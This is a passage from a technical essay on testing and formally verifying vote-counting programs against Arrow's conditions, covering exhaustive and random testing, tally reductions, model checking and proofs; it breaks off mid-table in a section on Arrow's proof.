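Tanaka derives unanimity more directly by replacing monotonicity and independence with a single condition. In its normal form, if society ranks x above y in one profile, it must also do so in any other profile where everyone who preferred x to y or was indifferent now prefers x. Tanaka calls this condition "monotonicity" too, but a rule can satisfy it through either the normal form or an inverse form. A program that prints voter 1's ballot upside down satisfies the inverse form, so a tester who mistook this condition for Arrow's would pass a program that lowers an alternative when voter 1 raises it.

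### What one unanimous election settles

If a program is known to accept every profile and satisfy monotonicity and independence, a tester can check non-imposition with one unanimous profile for each ordered pair of alternatives. Suppose everyone ranks x above y. If x finishes above y, the profile is a witness for that pair. If not, x can't finish above y in any profile, because if it did, monotonicity and independence would put x above y in the unanimous profile too. Refuting non-imposition therefore takes one profile instead of the 216 needed without those two conditions. Two elections cover every pair if everyone votes x, y, z in one and z, y, x in the other. A ranking and its reverse are enough for any number of alternatives.

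This saves work only if the tester has established monotonicity and independence by reasoning. If the tester has instead run all the profiles, the stored results already contain every witness. A sample without a breach is not enough, because either condition may still fail on an untested profile. Reading the source code can establish both conditions, for example when the program compares alternatives two at a time, uses only the votes on that pair, and never counts a vote for an alternative against it.

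Monotonicity alone still reduces the number of elections needed. By the second step of the proof, if z finishes above x in any profile, it also does so in some profile where every voter ranks z first. With three voters there are only eight such profiles, because each voter ranks the alternatives either z, x, y or z, y, x. The program with the faulty loop is monotonic, because raising an alternative never lowers its total or increases another's. It returns a three-way tie in all eight profiles, which proves that z can never beat x. With ten voters, the same proof takes 1,024 elections instead of more than 60 million.

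When a voting program violates monotonicity or independence, its failure to rank x above y when everyone prefers x does not prove that it is imposed. Plurality violates independence. If all three voters vote z, x, y, it ties x and y, but it ranks x above y when everyone puts x first. The Borda program with reversed points violates monotonicity. When everyone votes x, y, z, it prints z, y, x, so it fails on all three pairs, but it is not imposed, because it prints x, y, z when everyone votes z, y, x.

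The failed profile may still reveal a bug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Borda counting satisfies unanimity, so a single unanimous election exposes the reversed program.

Holliday and Kelley describe a theorem, proved by Murakami in 1968, that any rule that always returns a ranking and satisfies independence and strict non-imposition either always follows unanimous preferences or always reverses them. Suppose everyone votes x, y, z and the program prints y, x, z. It has reversed the voters on x and y but followed them on y and z, so if it returns a ranking for every profile, it must violate independence or strict non-imposition.

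### The 1963 version

Unanimity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Weak Pareto, replaced monotonicity and non-imposition in Arrow's 1963 list. Because the 1950 conditions imply unanimity when every profile is permitted, a proof that starts from unanimity covers every rule the older proof covered, and more. Arrow had argued that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could object to such a requirement. But in 1970 Amartya Sen showed that unanimity and unrestricted domain conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which that person's preferences prevail. This conflict matters more for judgments about social welfare than for counting ballots.

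After the change to unanimity, a tester looks for counterexamples instead of witnesses. Unanimity must hold in every profile taken by itself, so one profile can refute it. Plurality violates only independence among the 1950 conditions, but it also violates unanimity. With three voters and three alternatives, this happens in the six strict profiles in which all the ballots are identical, because the two losers tie even though every voter prefers one to the other. The tie doesn't appear in the output if the program announces only the winner.

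A tester who works from the 1963 list should keep the monotonicity test. A rule can satisfy unanimity without being monotonic, although Menton and Singh describe the 1963 condition as slightly stronger than monotonicity. Suppose a Hare program breaks ties for elimination by removing the alternative with the fewest Borda points. If every voter prefers x to y, then y has no first places while x remains, and it has fewer Borda points than x. The program therefore always removes y before x, so it satisfies unanimity on strict ballots. It still fails monotonicity in the 17-voter election in which two voters made x lose by raising it, because that election involves no ties.

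Menton and Singh also word the condition differently, requiring society to prefer x to y if one voter does and all the others are indifferent. In 1950, Arrow compared the combination of monotonicity and non-imposition to a similar principle of the economist Abram Bergson, but the two conditions do not imply it. A program that copies voter 1's ballot satisfies both, yet it declares a tie when voter 1 is indifferent and voter 2 alone prefers x. Strict ballots don't allow indifference, so a script based on this wording would have nothing to check and would pass even the reversed Borda program.

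## Non-dictatorship: does one voter always decide?

A program that copies voter 1's ballot passes every test described so far. Arrow's fifth condition rules it out.

Arrow calls a social welfare function *dictatorial* if one particular voter's strict preferences are always society's too, whatever the other voters' rankings are. Condition 5 requires that there be no such voter. When a dictator is indifferent between x and y, Arrow presumes that some or all of the other voters would choose between them.

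When ballots may contain ties, a test for a dictator should check only the pairs on which the voter has a strict preference. Suppose a program follows voter 1 and uses voter 2's ballot to break voter 1's ties. If voter 1 ties x and y above z, and voter 2 prefers y to x, the program prints y, x, z. This ranking differs from voter 1's ballot, but voter 1 is still a dictator because the program always follows voter 1's strict preferences. A script that compares the whole result with the whole ballot would wrongly report that voter 1 is not a dictator.

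### Why one election is not enough

A voter can agree with the whole result of an election without being a dictator. With three voters and three alternatives, pairwise majority returns exactly voter 1's ballot in 102 of the 216 strict profiles, or 47 percent. Voters 2 and 3 each match the result in the same number of profiles.

A voter who casts the deciding vote in one profile is not necessarily a dictator, because a dictator decides the result in every profile. If voter 2 ranks the options x, y, z and voter 3 ranks them z, y, x, their votes cancel out on every pair, and pairwise majority returns whatever ranking voter 1 submits. Voter 1 has this power only because of how the other two voted.

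The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Aanund Hylland's remark that, in a single profile, a "dictator" may just be someone who happened to be on the winning side of every issue under a democratic procedure. Xia (2021) ran into the same difficulty in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, which treats conditions as functions that give a rule a 1 or a 0 on each profile. A rule satisfies such a condition if it scores 1 on every profile. Xia could not express non-dictatorship in this form, because the condition allows a voter to get their way in many profiles, as long as each voter fails to do so in at least one.

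Restricting the profiles can make a democratic rule dictatorial in Arrow's sense. The encyclopedia's example is a three-member committee that decides by pairwise majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. He and his neighbour always outvote the third member, so Zelig's preferences always prevail and he counts as the dictator, although he only follows. Similarly, if a test generator for a three-voter majority program always gave voter 3 a copy of another voter's ballot, the test would wrongly report voter 3 as a dictator.

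### Looking for a witness

For each voter, the tester needs one profile in which that voter ranks x above y and society does not. The tester can start with a profile in which everyone else has the opposite ranking. To test voter 3, the tester can have voter 3 vote x, y, z and the others z, y, x. If the program prints anything other than x, y, z, the result leaves out at least one of voter 3's strict preferences, so voter 3 is not a dictator. A tie between x and y is enough here, although it would not count as a witness for non-imposition.

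A single election can sometimes show that no voter is a dictator. If three voters rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, then plurality, Borda and Hare all return a three-way tie, so none of the voters' strict preferences appear in the result.

A tester can check a large electorate without running a separate election for each voter, because a strict social ranking can match only one strict ballot. With three alternatives, the tester can divide 1,000 voters as evenly as possible among the six ballots. At most 167 voters will have a ballot that matches the result, and the rest can't be dictators. Dividing the remaining voters the same way leaves at most 28, then 5, then 1. A fifth election, in which everyone else opposes the last voter, usually shows whether that voter is a dictator.

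If the program still follows the suspect, the tester has to search other profiles. Proving that a voter is a dictator generally requires checking every profile, but two are enough if the program is known to satisfy monotonicity and independence. Arrow showed for two voters that, under these conditions, a voter who prevails on a pair when the other disagrees also prevails when the other is indifferent or agrees. The same argument works for any number of opponents. If voter 3 prevails when ranking x, y, z while all the others rank z, y, x, and again with the rankings swapped, voter 3 is a dictator, because those two elections cover all six ordered pairs.

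### A tally that starts over with each ballot

Suppose a programmer sets the totals to zero inside the loop that reads the ballots instead of before it. Each new ballot then erases the ones before it, and only the last ballot counts. The effect on the test depends on the voting rule. In this example, voters 1 and 2 vote z, y, x, and voter 3, whose ballot comes last, votes x, y, z:

| | Borda | Plurality |
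|---|---|---|
| Correct social ranking | z, y, x | z, x, y |
| Totals in the faulty program | x 2, y 1, z 0 | x 1, y 0, z 0 |
| Faulty social ranking | x, y, z | x, then y and z tied |
| Is voter 3 a dictator by Arrow's definition? | Yes | No |
| Does voter 3 always pick the winner? | Yes | Yes |

The faulty Borda program copies voter 3's ballot. Its output matches voter 3's preference on every pair in all 216 profiles, so the program fails the test.

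The faulty plurality program gives voter 3's second and third choices no points, so they always tie. Voter 3 prefers one to the other but society does not, so by Arrow's definition voter 3 is not a dictator and the program passes. It also gets the same results on the other four tests as a correct plurality program, although its ranking is right in only 24 of the 216 profiles, those in which all three voters have the same favourite.

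A version of the test that checks winners catches the fault. Reny (2001), in *Arrow’s theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, defines a dictator for both kinds of function. If the function returns a ranking, a dictator is a voter whose order of every pair is always society's order. If it returns a winner, a dictator is a voter whose top choice always wins. To show that a voter is not a dictator in the second sense, the tester must find a profile in which that voter's favourite is not the sole winner. The faulty plurality program has no such profile for voter 3.

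On strict ballots, the winner version is a stricter test than Arrow's. A voter who gets their way on every pair also gets their favourite as sole winner, so any program that passes the winner version also passes Arrow's. The plurality program shows that a program can pass Arrow's version and still fail the winner version. A tester whose program returns rankings should therefore run the winner version too.

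### Voters with extra weight

Arrow's condition does not require equal votes. A shareholder who casts one vote per share may have far more influence than anyone else without being a dictator. How large a share makes a dictator depends on the rule:

| Rule, with three alternatives | Share of votes needed to always pick the sole winner | Share needed to be a dictator by Arrow's definition |
|---|---|---|
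| Pairwise majority | More than 1/2 | More than 1/2 |
| Plurality, Hare | More than 1/2 | No share is enough |
| Borda | More than 2/3 | More than 2/3 |

Under pairwise majority, a shareholder with 51 of 100 shares wins every comparison and is therefore a dictator. Transferring one of those shares to another voter ends the dictatorship, because the others can then force a tie. Under plurality, a majority shareholder picks the winner, but the others can decide the order of the losers.

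Under the Borda count, having the other voters reverse one voter's ballot can fail to produce a witness against dictatorship. Suppose a shareholder with 60 shares votes x, y, z, and the other 40 shares vote z, y, x. The totals are x 120, y 100 and z 80, which matches the large shareholder's ballot. If the others vote y, z, x instead, y finishes first with 140 points to x's 120. Each opposing share now puts y two points ahead of x, while each of the large shareholder's shares puts x only one point ahead of y. The shareholder therefore needs more than twice as many shares as everyone else combined to be a dictator. With four alternatives, the shareholder needs more than three times as many, or more than three quarters of the total.

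If the reversed ballots produce no witness, the tester should have the suspect rank x directly above y and everyone else rank y first and x last.

If a company's rules give each share one vote and one shareholder owns 51 percent of the shares, a correct program that uses pairwise majority should have a dictator. The program then fails the non-dictatorship test because of how the shares are divided. The tester can confirm this by replacing each shareholder's ballot with one identical ballot per share and checking that the result stays the same.

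### Partial dictators and ruling groups

A rule that elects voter 1's favourite in every profile except one satisfies non-dictatorship. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, call it an "almost-dictatorship" and propose a stronger condition, *Local Non-Dictatorship*, which applies to one profile at a time. The tester keeps the other voters' ballots fixed and tries every ballot for voter 1. If voter 1's favourite wins each time, the rule violates Local Non-Dictatorship at that profile.

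With three voters and three alternatives, voters 2 and 3 can cast 36 combinations of ballots. Under the almost-dictatorship, voter 1 alone decides the winner in 35 of them. With correct Borda and pairwise majority programs, this happens in six, when the other two rank the alternatives in opposite orders. With plurality, it never happens if a tie for first place does not count as a win. A few such cases are therefore normal, but 35 out of 36 would point to a fault.

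A voter can also control some pairs and not others, as Blau's Glutton did. Suppose x and y belong to one party, which voter 1 leads, and z belongs to another. The program orders x and y as the leader does. It then puts z above both if a majority prefers z to whichever of x and y the leader prefers, and below both otherwise. The leader is not a dictator, because the others can put z last when the leader puts it first.

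Other tests catch this program. Suppose the leader votes y, x, z and the others vote y, z, x. The program prints y, x, z. If the leader then moves x to the top, the program compares z with x instead of with y, and prints z, x, y. Raising x has moved it below z, which violates monotonicity. The order of y and z has also changed. This violates independence, because no voter changed how they ranked those two.

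If ties no longer have to be transitive but Arrow's other requirements stay in place, a small group can rule together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Allan Gibbard showed that the only social welfare functions left are what he called "liberum veto oligarchies", in which society ranks x above y whenever all members of the group do, and never when any member strictly prefers y. The group may have only one member, in which case it is a dictatorship.

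Suppose voters 1 and 2 form the group, and the program declares a tie whenever they disagree. Neither is a dictator, since each can block the other. But on some ballots, such as when one ranks x, y, z and the other ranks y, z, x, the program returns no ranking, as pairwise majority does with two voters. This happens in 72 of the 216 strict profiles, so the program fails the admissibility test.

Suppose a programmer writing a Borda program limits the counting loop to three ballots during development and forgets to remove the limit. In an election with 100 voters, only the first three ballots then affect the result. The program still gets the same results as a correct Borda program on tests of Arrow's five conditions.

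Non-dictatorship also allows a program that prints the last voter's ballot in reverse order, although monotonicity rules it out. That voter controls the entire result but is not a dictator in either version of the test, because the program does the opposite of what they want.

### Swapping two ballots

A test of equal treatment catches the plurality program with the tally fault, the three-ballot limit and the upside-down ballot. A rule treats voters equally, or is *anonymous*, if the result does not depend on who cast which ballot. Beckert and colleagues write the test as a short C program that takes two profiles, identical except that two voters have swapped ballots, runs the voting program on both, and checks that the results match.

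In the election with the tally fault, voters 1 and 2 ranked the candidates z, y, x and voter 3 ranked them x, y, z. The faulty plurality program elected x. If voters 1 and 3 exchange ballots, it elects z. A correct program would elect z both times.

Any reordering of the ballots can be made by swapping neighbours in the file, so a tester who checks every profile needs to try only those swaps. For three voters and three alternatives, the 216 stored results are enough. Profiles with the same tally of ballots form a group, which gives 56 groups, and the program must print the same ranking for every profile in a group.

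Anonymity implies non-dictatorship when there are at least two voters who may disagree. Grossi (2021) notes in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that dictatorships are not anonymous. Suppose voter 1 is a dictator who prefers x to y, and voter 2 prefers y to x. The program must then put x above y. If the two voters exchange ballots, it must put y above x, but anonymity requires the result to stay the same.

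Unlike non-dictatorship, anonymity must hold for every profile, so a hundred swaps of ballots that leave the winner unchanged do not prove it. Some faults appear only in ties. Python's Counter lists candidates with equal totals in the order it first encountered them. If three voters have three different favourites, a plurality program that relies on this order elects the favourite on the first ballot it reads. Such ties occur in only 48 of the 216 profiles. Nobody is a dictator, because the other two voters can outvote the first.

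A proof can establish anonymity for every input. *A Hoare Logic for Symmetry Properties* (2025) verifies a small program for two voters and two candidates by splitting it into two parts. The first part counts the votes, and the counts stay the same if the voters exchange ballots. The second part uses only the counts, so the winner stays the same too. *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) uses the proof checker Coq to prove the corresponding fact for simple majority, that swapping two voters' preferences leaves the number of each kind of preference unchanged. Neither argument would work for the program with the tally fault, because its totals depend on which ballot comes last.

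Strong anonymity requires the result to stay the same when any two voters exchange ballots, which is the wrong requirement when the rules give voters unequal votes on purpose. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) distinguishes it from ordinary anonymity, which applies only to exchanges between voters with the same voting rights. In a company with holdings of 50, 25 and 25 shares, exchanging the ballots of the two smaller shareholders must leave the result unchanged. Exchanging the largest shareholder's ballot with another may change the result, and a program whose result never changes after such exchanges is probably ignoring the shares.

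## How many elections to run

A tester who runs a program on all 216 strict profiles settles each of Arrow's conditions for three voters and three alternatives, but learns nothing certain about four voters. Larger sizes soon become impractical. With three alternatives, n voters can produce 6 to the power n strict profiles:

| Voters | Strict profiles | Tallies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 56 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 252 |
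| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 |
| 17 | about 17 trillion | 26,334 |
| 30 | about 2 × 10²³ | 324,632 |

A tally records how many voters cast each kind of ballot but not who cast them. A program that counts 1,000 elections a second needs 17 hours to count all the profiles with ten voters and more than 500 years to count all those with 17. It can count all the 17-voter tallies in 26 seconds.

Running the program on every possible profile is the right choice whenever this finishes in reasonable time. It requires no assumptions about the program and no access to its source code, and it finds a fault even if the fault affects only one profile.

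### When tallies are enough

Testing one profile per tally is safe only if the program's result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot, and the tester has to show this first. Suppose a plurality program counts ballots with Python's `groupby` function, which groups equal items only when they are next to each other, and stores each group's size under the alternative's name. If the first choices in the file are x, y, x, the second group of x overwrites the first, so the program gives x and y one vote each and declares a tie. A tester who tried only sorted profiles, such as x, x, y, would miss the fault because the program counts those correctly.

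Beckert and colleagues prove that a reduction of this kind is sound under four conditions. They state them for any symmetry, meaning any change to a profile that should change the result in a predictable way, such as reordering the ballots:

1. The program respects the symmetry. For reordered ballots, this means that the result stays the same.
2. The program has the desired property on every profile in the reduced set.
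3. Every possible profile can be reached from one in the reduced set by applying the symmetry zero or more times.
4. The property survives the symmetry. If it holds for a profile and its result, it also holds for the changed profile and the correspondingly changed result.

The `groupby` program breaks condition 1. Conditions 3 and 4 do not involve the program, so a tester can prove them once and reuse the proofs for other programs. Condition 3 is easy to prove for sorted profiles, because anyone can rearrange a sorted list into any other order. Condition 4 holds for admissibility, because reordering the ballots does not affect whether the output is a ranking. Condition 4 fails for the claim "voter 1 gets their way", which names a voter, but this hardly matters here because a program that ignores who cast which ballot has no dictator.

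The theorem covers properties of single elections, but the same reasoning extends to monotonicity and independence. If the result depends only on the tally, any two profiles that violate one of these conditions have tallies that violate it too. To test monotonicity with 17 voters, the tester takes each tally, raises one alternative by one place on one voter's ballot, and compares the stored results for the old and new tallies. This makes 244,188 comparisons from 26,334 runs. To test independence for x and y, the tester sorts the tallies into 18 groups by how many voters prefer x to y and checks that the social order of x and y is the same throughout each group.

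If a program also treats all alternatives alike, it needs testing on only 4,389 of the 26,334 tallies, because renaming the alternatives only renames them in the result. This reduction doesn't apply to a program that breaks ties by the order of the candidate file. Adding alternatives makes testing harder. With four alternatives there are 24 strict ballots, so 17 voters can produce about 89 billion tallies.

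The same reduction makes it practical to reason about one very large election. In *Counting by the Book*, Horowitz (2026) wrote a program that counts Alaska's ranked-choice elections and proved it correct in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The 192,289 ballots cast in the 2022 special election for the US House contained only 691 distinct ranking patterns. Horowitz proved that counting the patterns, each weighted by its number of voters, gives the same result as counting all the ballots.

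### Random elections

If a share p of profiles reveals a fault and the tester draws N profiles at random, the chance that none of them reveals it is (1 − p)^N. With three voters and three alternatives, pairwise majority returns a cycle on 12 of the 216 strict profiles, so p is 1/18. Ten random elections have a 56 percent chance of missing every cycle. That chance falls below 5 percent with 53 elections and to 0.3 percent with 100.

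Random runs waste effort when there are few possible profiles. A tester who draws 216 random profiles for three voters will see only about 137 different ones on average. The same number of runs is enough to test each of the 216 possible profiles once.

Random sampling is more useful for large electorates, because the formula does not contain the total number of profiles. Ten thousand elections with 17 voters cover less than a billionth of the possible profiles, yet they will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 1 percent of profiles. Cochran and Kiniry (2011), in *Modeling Test Cases for Voting*, overlook this when they call random testing inadequate because it explores a vanishing fraction of the possible ballot boxes. But their objection applies to rare faults. In the Irish system they studied, a single transferable vote with several seats, a program has separate branches for ties,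 surpluses and ballots that run out of names. Some of these branches rarely run in large random elections. Under impartial culture, all three alternatives tie on first places in 22 percent of elections with three voters, but in only about 0.3 percent of those with 300.

Cochran and Kiniry instead list the possible outcomes for a candidate, eight ways to win and eight to lose, such as winning a seat with a surplus in the first round or losing a tie-breaker. They then use Alloy, a tool that searches for examples that fit a logical description, to find the smallest set of ballots that produces each combination of outcomes. Each test covers a known combination and is small enough for a person to check by hand.

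#### What a clean run means

Suppose 10,000 random elections show no fault. If p were 0.0003 or more, the chance of this result would be less than 5 percent, so the tester can reasonably conclude that p is below 0.0003. For N elections with no fault, the limit is about 3/N. With ten voters, a share of 0.0003 still allows more than 18,000 faulty profiles. The 5 percent is not the probability that the program has a fault, because that depends on how likely a fault was before the test, which the test cannot determine.

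For conditions that compare two elections, p is the share of comparisons that reveal a breach, which can be much smaller than the share of profiles involved in one. Under Borda with three voters, 97 percent of profiles are involved in a breach of independence. Suppose the tester draws a profile and a pair of alternatives at random, then redraws each ballot while keeping that voter's order of the pair. The social order of the pair changes in only 19 percent of these comparisons, so the tester needs 15 of them to bring the risk of missing the breach below 5 percent, rather than the one that would be enough if p were 97 percent.

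The share p also depends on how the tester generates the profiles. Suppose a Hare program crashes when one alternative has all the first places, perhaps because it looks for the lowest count above zero among the others. With ten voters under impartial culture, this happens once in 19,683 elections, so there is a 60 percent chance that it never appears in 10,000 random elections. If every tally is equally likely, it happens once in 91 elections, and the chance that it never appears in 500 is 0.4 percent. But cycles with three voters are more common under impartial culture, where they occur in 5.6 percent of elections, against 3.6 percent when every tally is equally likely. A tester can therefore split the runs between the two models, which at worst doubles the number needed.

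The same reasoning shows how many random elections it takes to cover the 864 combinations in the free-triple check for four alternatives and three voters. After 1,000 random strict profiles, about eight combinations are still missing on average. After 2,450, the chance that any is missing is below 1 percent. That is about a sixth of the 13,824 profiles in an exhaustive run.

### Searching with a bounded model checker

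A bounded model checker needs the source code but does not run the elections one at a time. The tester fixes the number of voters and alternatives, then adds assumptions, such as "every ballot is a valid ranking", and an assertion that should hold at the end. The tool treats the ballots as unknowns and builds the logical formula described earlier, unrolling each loop into as many copies of its body as an election of that size requires. A program called a solver then looks for a solution to the formula, which exists exactly when some permitted input breaks the assertion.

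Kirsten and Cailloux (2018), in *Towards automatic argumentation about voting rules*, used this method to check that Borda never elects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. They had the tool search for a counterexample with five alternatives, and it ruled one out for up to 26 voters within half an hour per case. When they instead asked for a profile in which every voter prefers one alternative to another and the less preferred one loses, the tool found one in under ten seconds at every size they tried, since it can stop at the first solution.

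The difference in speed helps when testing non-imposition and non-dictatorship. These conditions require certain profiles to exist, so the tester can use the tool to find a witness. For non-imposition, the query is "find a profile in which z finishes above x", repeated for each ordered pair. For non-dictatorship, it is "find a profile in which voter 1 prefers x to y and the social ranking does not put x above y". If the tool finds no such profile for any pair, voter 1 is a dictator at that size. The slow case, where the solver must rule out every profile, arises only when the program fails the condition.

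#### Two copies of the program

Monotonicity and independence compare two elections, so the tester writes a short program that runs the voting code twice, with separate variables for each run. This technique is called *self-composition*. Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Vote Counting Schemes Using Light-weight and Heavy-weight Methods*, applied it to a plurality program in which each ballot names one alternative. The test assumes that one voter changes their ballot from another alternative to m between the two elections, and that all other voters keep their ballots. It then asserts that if m wins the first election, m also wins the second. The model checker LLBMC verified this for up to 15 alternatives and 10 votes in less than 1,500 seconds.

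A test of independence would assume that each voter orders x and y the same way in both profiles, then assert that the two social rankings order x and y the same way.

Two runs are much harder to analyse than one, because the solver has to consider every combination of what each run might do. Beckert and colleagues reduce the work by weaving the copies together, so that both count the same ballot at the same time. They tried this on the test of equal treatment, in which two voters exchange ballots. The totals in the two copies are the same until the first of these voters is counted, may differ by one vote for each of two alternatives until the second is counted, and are then the same again. The tester gives the tool this relation, so the tool does not have to work out the totals themselves. With ten alternatives and a 30-minute limit, the tool could handle about 7 ballots in the plain version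 and about 25 in the woven version.

#### Timings for the majority criterion

Beckert and colleagues also timed a condition that needs only one run. The *majority criterion* requires that an alternative named by more than half the voters wins. They checked it for a plurality program with ten alternatives, using the model checker CBMC on a laptop processor. They did this first with ballots in any order, then with the added assumption that the ballots were sorted:

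| Ballots | Seconds, sorted | Seconds, any order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 41.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 84.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | over 1,800 |
| 50 | 194.2 | not reached |
| 90 | 1,369.6 | not reached |

The tool ran out of time with 95 sorted ballots. Ninety sorted ballots over ten alternatives can form about 1.7 trillion different profiles. A computer would have to run more than a billion elections a second to cover them all in 23 minutes. The solver instead rules out large groups of profiles with a single inference.

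The sorted column depends on condition 1 above, that the order of the ballots does not affect the result. For a conclusion about 90 ballots, this condition must hold for 90 ballots, but the bounded check of equal treatment reached only about 25. To use the last rows of the table, a tester therefore needs a proof of equal treatment that holds for any number of ballots.

### Proofs for every size

A *deductive verifier* provides such proofs. It relies on a *loop invariant* instead of unrolling the loop. The invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves, so it is still true when the loop ends, however many passes there were. However, a person usually has to find the invariant.

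Beckert and colleagues used the verifier KeY to prove that a plurality program treats voters equally for any number of ballots and alternatives. The sorted column depends on this property. They also proved equal treatment of alternatives, monotonicity and two further conditions for plurality, Borda, approval voting and range voting. (Approval voters mark every alternative they accept, and range voters give each a score.) Each proof took 28 to 71 lines of specification and fewer than ten manual steps. The team could prove equal treatment of voters only by weaving the two copies of the program together.

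These programs announce only a winner, so the monotonicity proofs cover the winner version of the condition, not Arrow's full condition on rankings. A program could use the same verified code to find the winner and still fail Arrow's test if it had the sorting error described under monotonicity, which puts the right winner first but lists the losers in the wrong order.

Goré and Meumann's *Proving the Monotonicity Criterion for a Plurality Vote-Counting Program* proves the same property with HOL4, a proof assistant that accepts only proofs built from eight basic rules of inference. The main argument is short. Suppose w wins, and some voters then switch to w while the others keep their votes. By induction on the list of ballots, w has at least as many votes as before, and every other alternative has at most as many, so w still has more votes than each of the others. Most of the work went into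 proving that the program returns w exactly when w has more votes than every other alternative. The program has 24 lines and the proof has 590. Writing and verifying them took three weeks, after seven weeks learning HOL4.

The proof covers Goré and Meumann's handwritten translation of the program into logic, not the program itself. The two can behave differently. For example, 0 − 1 equals 0 in HOL4's natural numbers but −1 in the original programming language. This program never subtracts from zero votes, but another might. The translation can be run directly, but it took 40 minutes to count 25,000 votes for 160 candidates, while the original program counted 250 million votes in under seven minutes.

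A failed proof attempt does not produce a counterexample, and Goré and Meumann warn that one can spend a long time trying to prove something false. Running small elections first saves effort, because an hour of testing can show that the program violates a condition.

#### Recent verified software

More recent projects verify code that people can use. In *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny*, Büttner, Dießl and colleagues (2025) wrote programs for score voting (also called range voting), Borda, Hare and the single transferable vote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that each program matches a mathematical description of its rule. Dafny then generated ordinary code, which now runs their voting websites.

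They prove that the Hare program carries out the Hare rule, including the removal of all alternatives tied for last place. The proofs don't cover monotonicity, which the Hare rule lacks, and the team lists fairness conditions as future work. The proofs assume valid input, such as ballots that never name the same candidate twice. One version of the website checks this with handwritten code before calling the verified program. Büttner and colleagues point out that this code needs thorough testing, because a mistake there could make the verified program behave incorrectly. Random elections with malformed ballots are a sensible way to test it.

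Horowitz's Alaska project has a different weak point: only a reader can judge whether her specification matches the state's election law. The specification follows the law clause by clause, and Lean checks that her program returns exactly the outcomes the specification permits, including every possible outcome when a tie is settled by lot. Across 115 contests, she found 75 ballot records that her program counts differently from a second program, which she wrote to reproduce the official results, but the differences changed no winner. All 75 ballots came from voters who had given two candidates the same rank or one candidate several ranks. A generator of strict ballots would never produce such records, so its p is zero, and running more elections would not reveal the differences.

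She could not verify the software that Alaska used, because it is proprietary. Testers in that position can only run elections and compare results.

Proving properties of a voting rule itself is separate work. Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021), in *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, built a framework for such proofs and used it to verify properties of Split Cycle, the method mentioned earlier for deciding when one candidate defeats another. Such a proof applies to a program only if someone also proves that the program computes the rule.

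### Do faults show up in small elections?

Beckert and colleagues defend stopping at a modest size on the grounds that typical faults already appear in small cases. This is the *small-scope hypothesis*, which they take from the computer scientist Daniel Jackson. It is an empirical claim, not a theorem, and voting programs provide evidence for and against it.

Kirsten and Cailloux's results favour testing small elections. Their tool needed only three voters and three alternatives to show that Borda can fail to elect an alternative that beats each of the others one to one. It also tested *reinforcement*, a version of the consistency criterion that allows for ties. Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, exactly those winners should win when the groups vote together. Copeland's rule broke this with four voters. Black's rule, which elects the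 alternative that beats all others one to one if there is one and otherwise uses Borda, broke it with five.

The election scheme of the Conference on Automated Deduction also fails in a small case. It fills seats one at a time, and a candidate needs more than half the votes to win one. Suppose there are two seats and five voters. Three voters rank x first, y second and w third, one ranks w above z, and one ranks z above w. The three voters elect x, and because the scheme does not use up their ballots, they elect y too. Beckert and colleagues tested whether each winner has a separate group of supporters large enough to meet the threshold. Two such groups would need six voters, and there are only five. The researchers' checker found even smaller counterexamples.

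The 17-voter election in which raising x makes it lose under Hare counts against the hypothesis, because no smaller electorate produces such a failure without a tie. A search limited to ten voters would find no such failure in a program that stops and asks for a decision whenever there is a tie.

Beckert and colleagues conclude that bounds of 20 to 30 ballots, or about 100 with sorting, are high enough even for more complex rules. But the same paper reports that in preliminary experiments, more complex rules lowered the bounds the tool could reach and needed higher ones for reliable evidence. The Hare example supports the second statement, because Hare compares totals in every round rather than once, as plurality does, and each round can require a few more voters to set up a failure.

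Small scope also applies to the number of alternatives. Stable Voting, for example, fails monotonicity with four alternatives and only four voters. A tester with limited time may do better to add one alternative than ten voters.

A fixed limit in the code can cause a fault that appears only above a certain number of voters, which may be small or large. The Borda program that reads only the first three ballots is correct on all 216 three-voter profiles and wrong on many with four voters. A million elections with ten voters each would not expose the program with 16-bit totals, but one election with 40,000 identical ballots would, because the favourite's total typically wraps around to −25,536. The tester should therefore look for such limits in the source code or the documentation and run at least one election on each side of them.

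For Hare, a moderate sample of larger elections can find monotonicity failures that a complete search of small ones misses. At the 4.6 percent rate given earlier for 17 voters under impartial culture, 64 random profiles have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that allows a failure without ties. For each profile, the script has to move ballots from the runner-up to the winner, several at a time, until the runner-up drops to last place. If the tester has proved that the program ignores who cast which ballot, checking all 26,334 tallies shows for certain whether it can fail with 17 voters.

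## Why no program should pass all five tests

A program can pass any four of the five tests, but none can pass all five. Arrow proved this for elections with at least three alternatives and at least two voters who may cast any ballot. Specifically, he proved that a social welfare function must be either imposed or dictatorial if it satisfies monotonicity and independence and returns a ranking for every profile. He noted that the result covers plurality voting and every scheme of proportional representation, "no matter how complicated". If a program passes all five tests, either the tests contain a mistake or the set of ballots is restricted.

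The theorem applies separately to each size of election with at least two voters and three alternatives, so a program must fail at least one test at every such size it accepts. The smallest of these sizes has only 36 strict profiles, so running every test on all 36 will find a failure.

### Arrow's proof as a series of runs

Suppose a program for two voters passes admissibility, monotonicity, independence and non-imposition. It then follows unanimous votes, as shown earlier. Suppose also that in some profile voter 1 prefers x to y, voter 2 prefers y to x, and the program puts x above y. By independence, it must do so whenever the two voters split this way.

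The table shows the consequences over five runs. In each run, an earlier result fixes the order of one pair and unanimity fixes another. Transitivity then gives the whole ranking, which includes a new pair on which voter 1 defeats voter 2.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Earlier result | Both voters prefer | Social ranking | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
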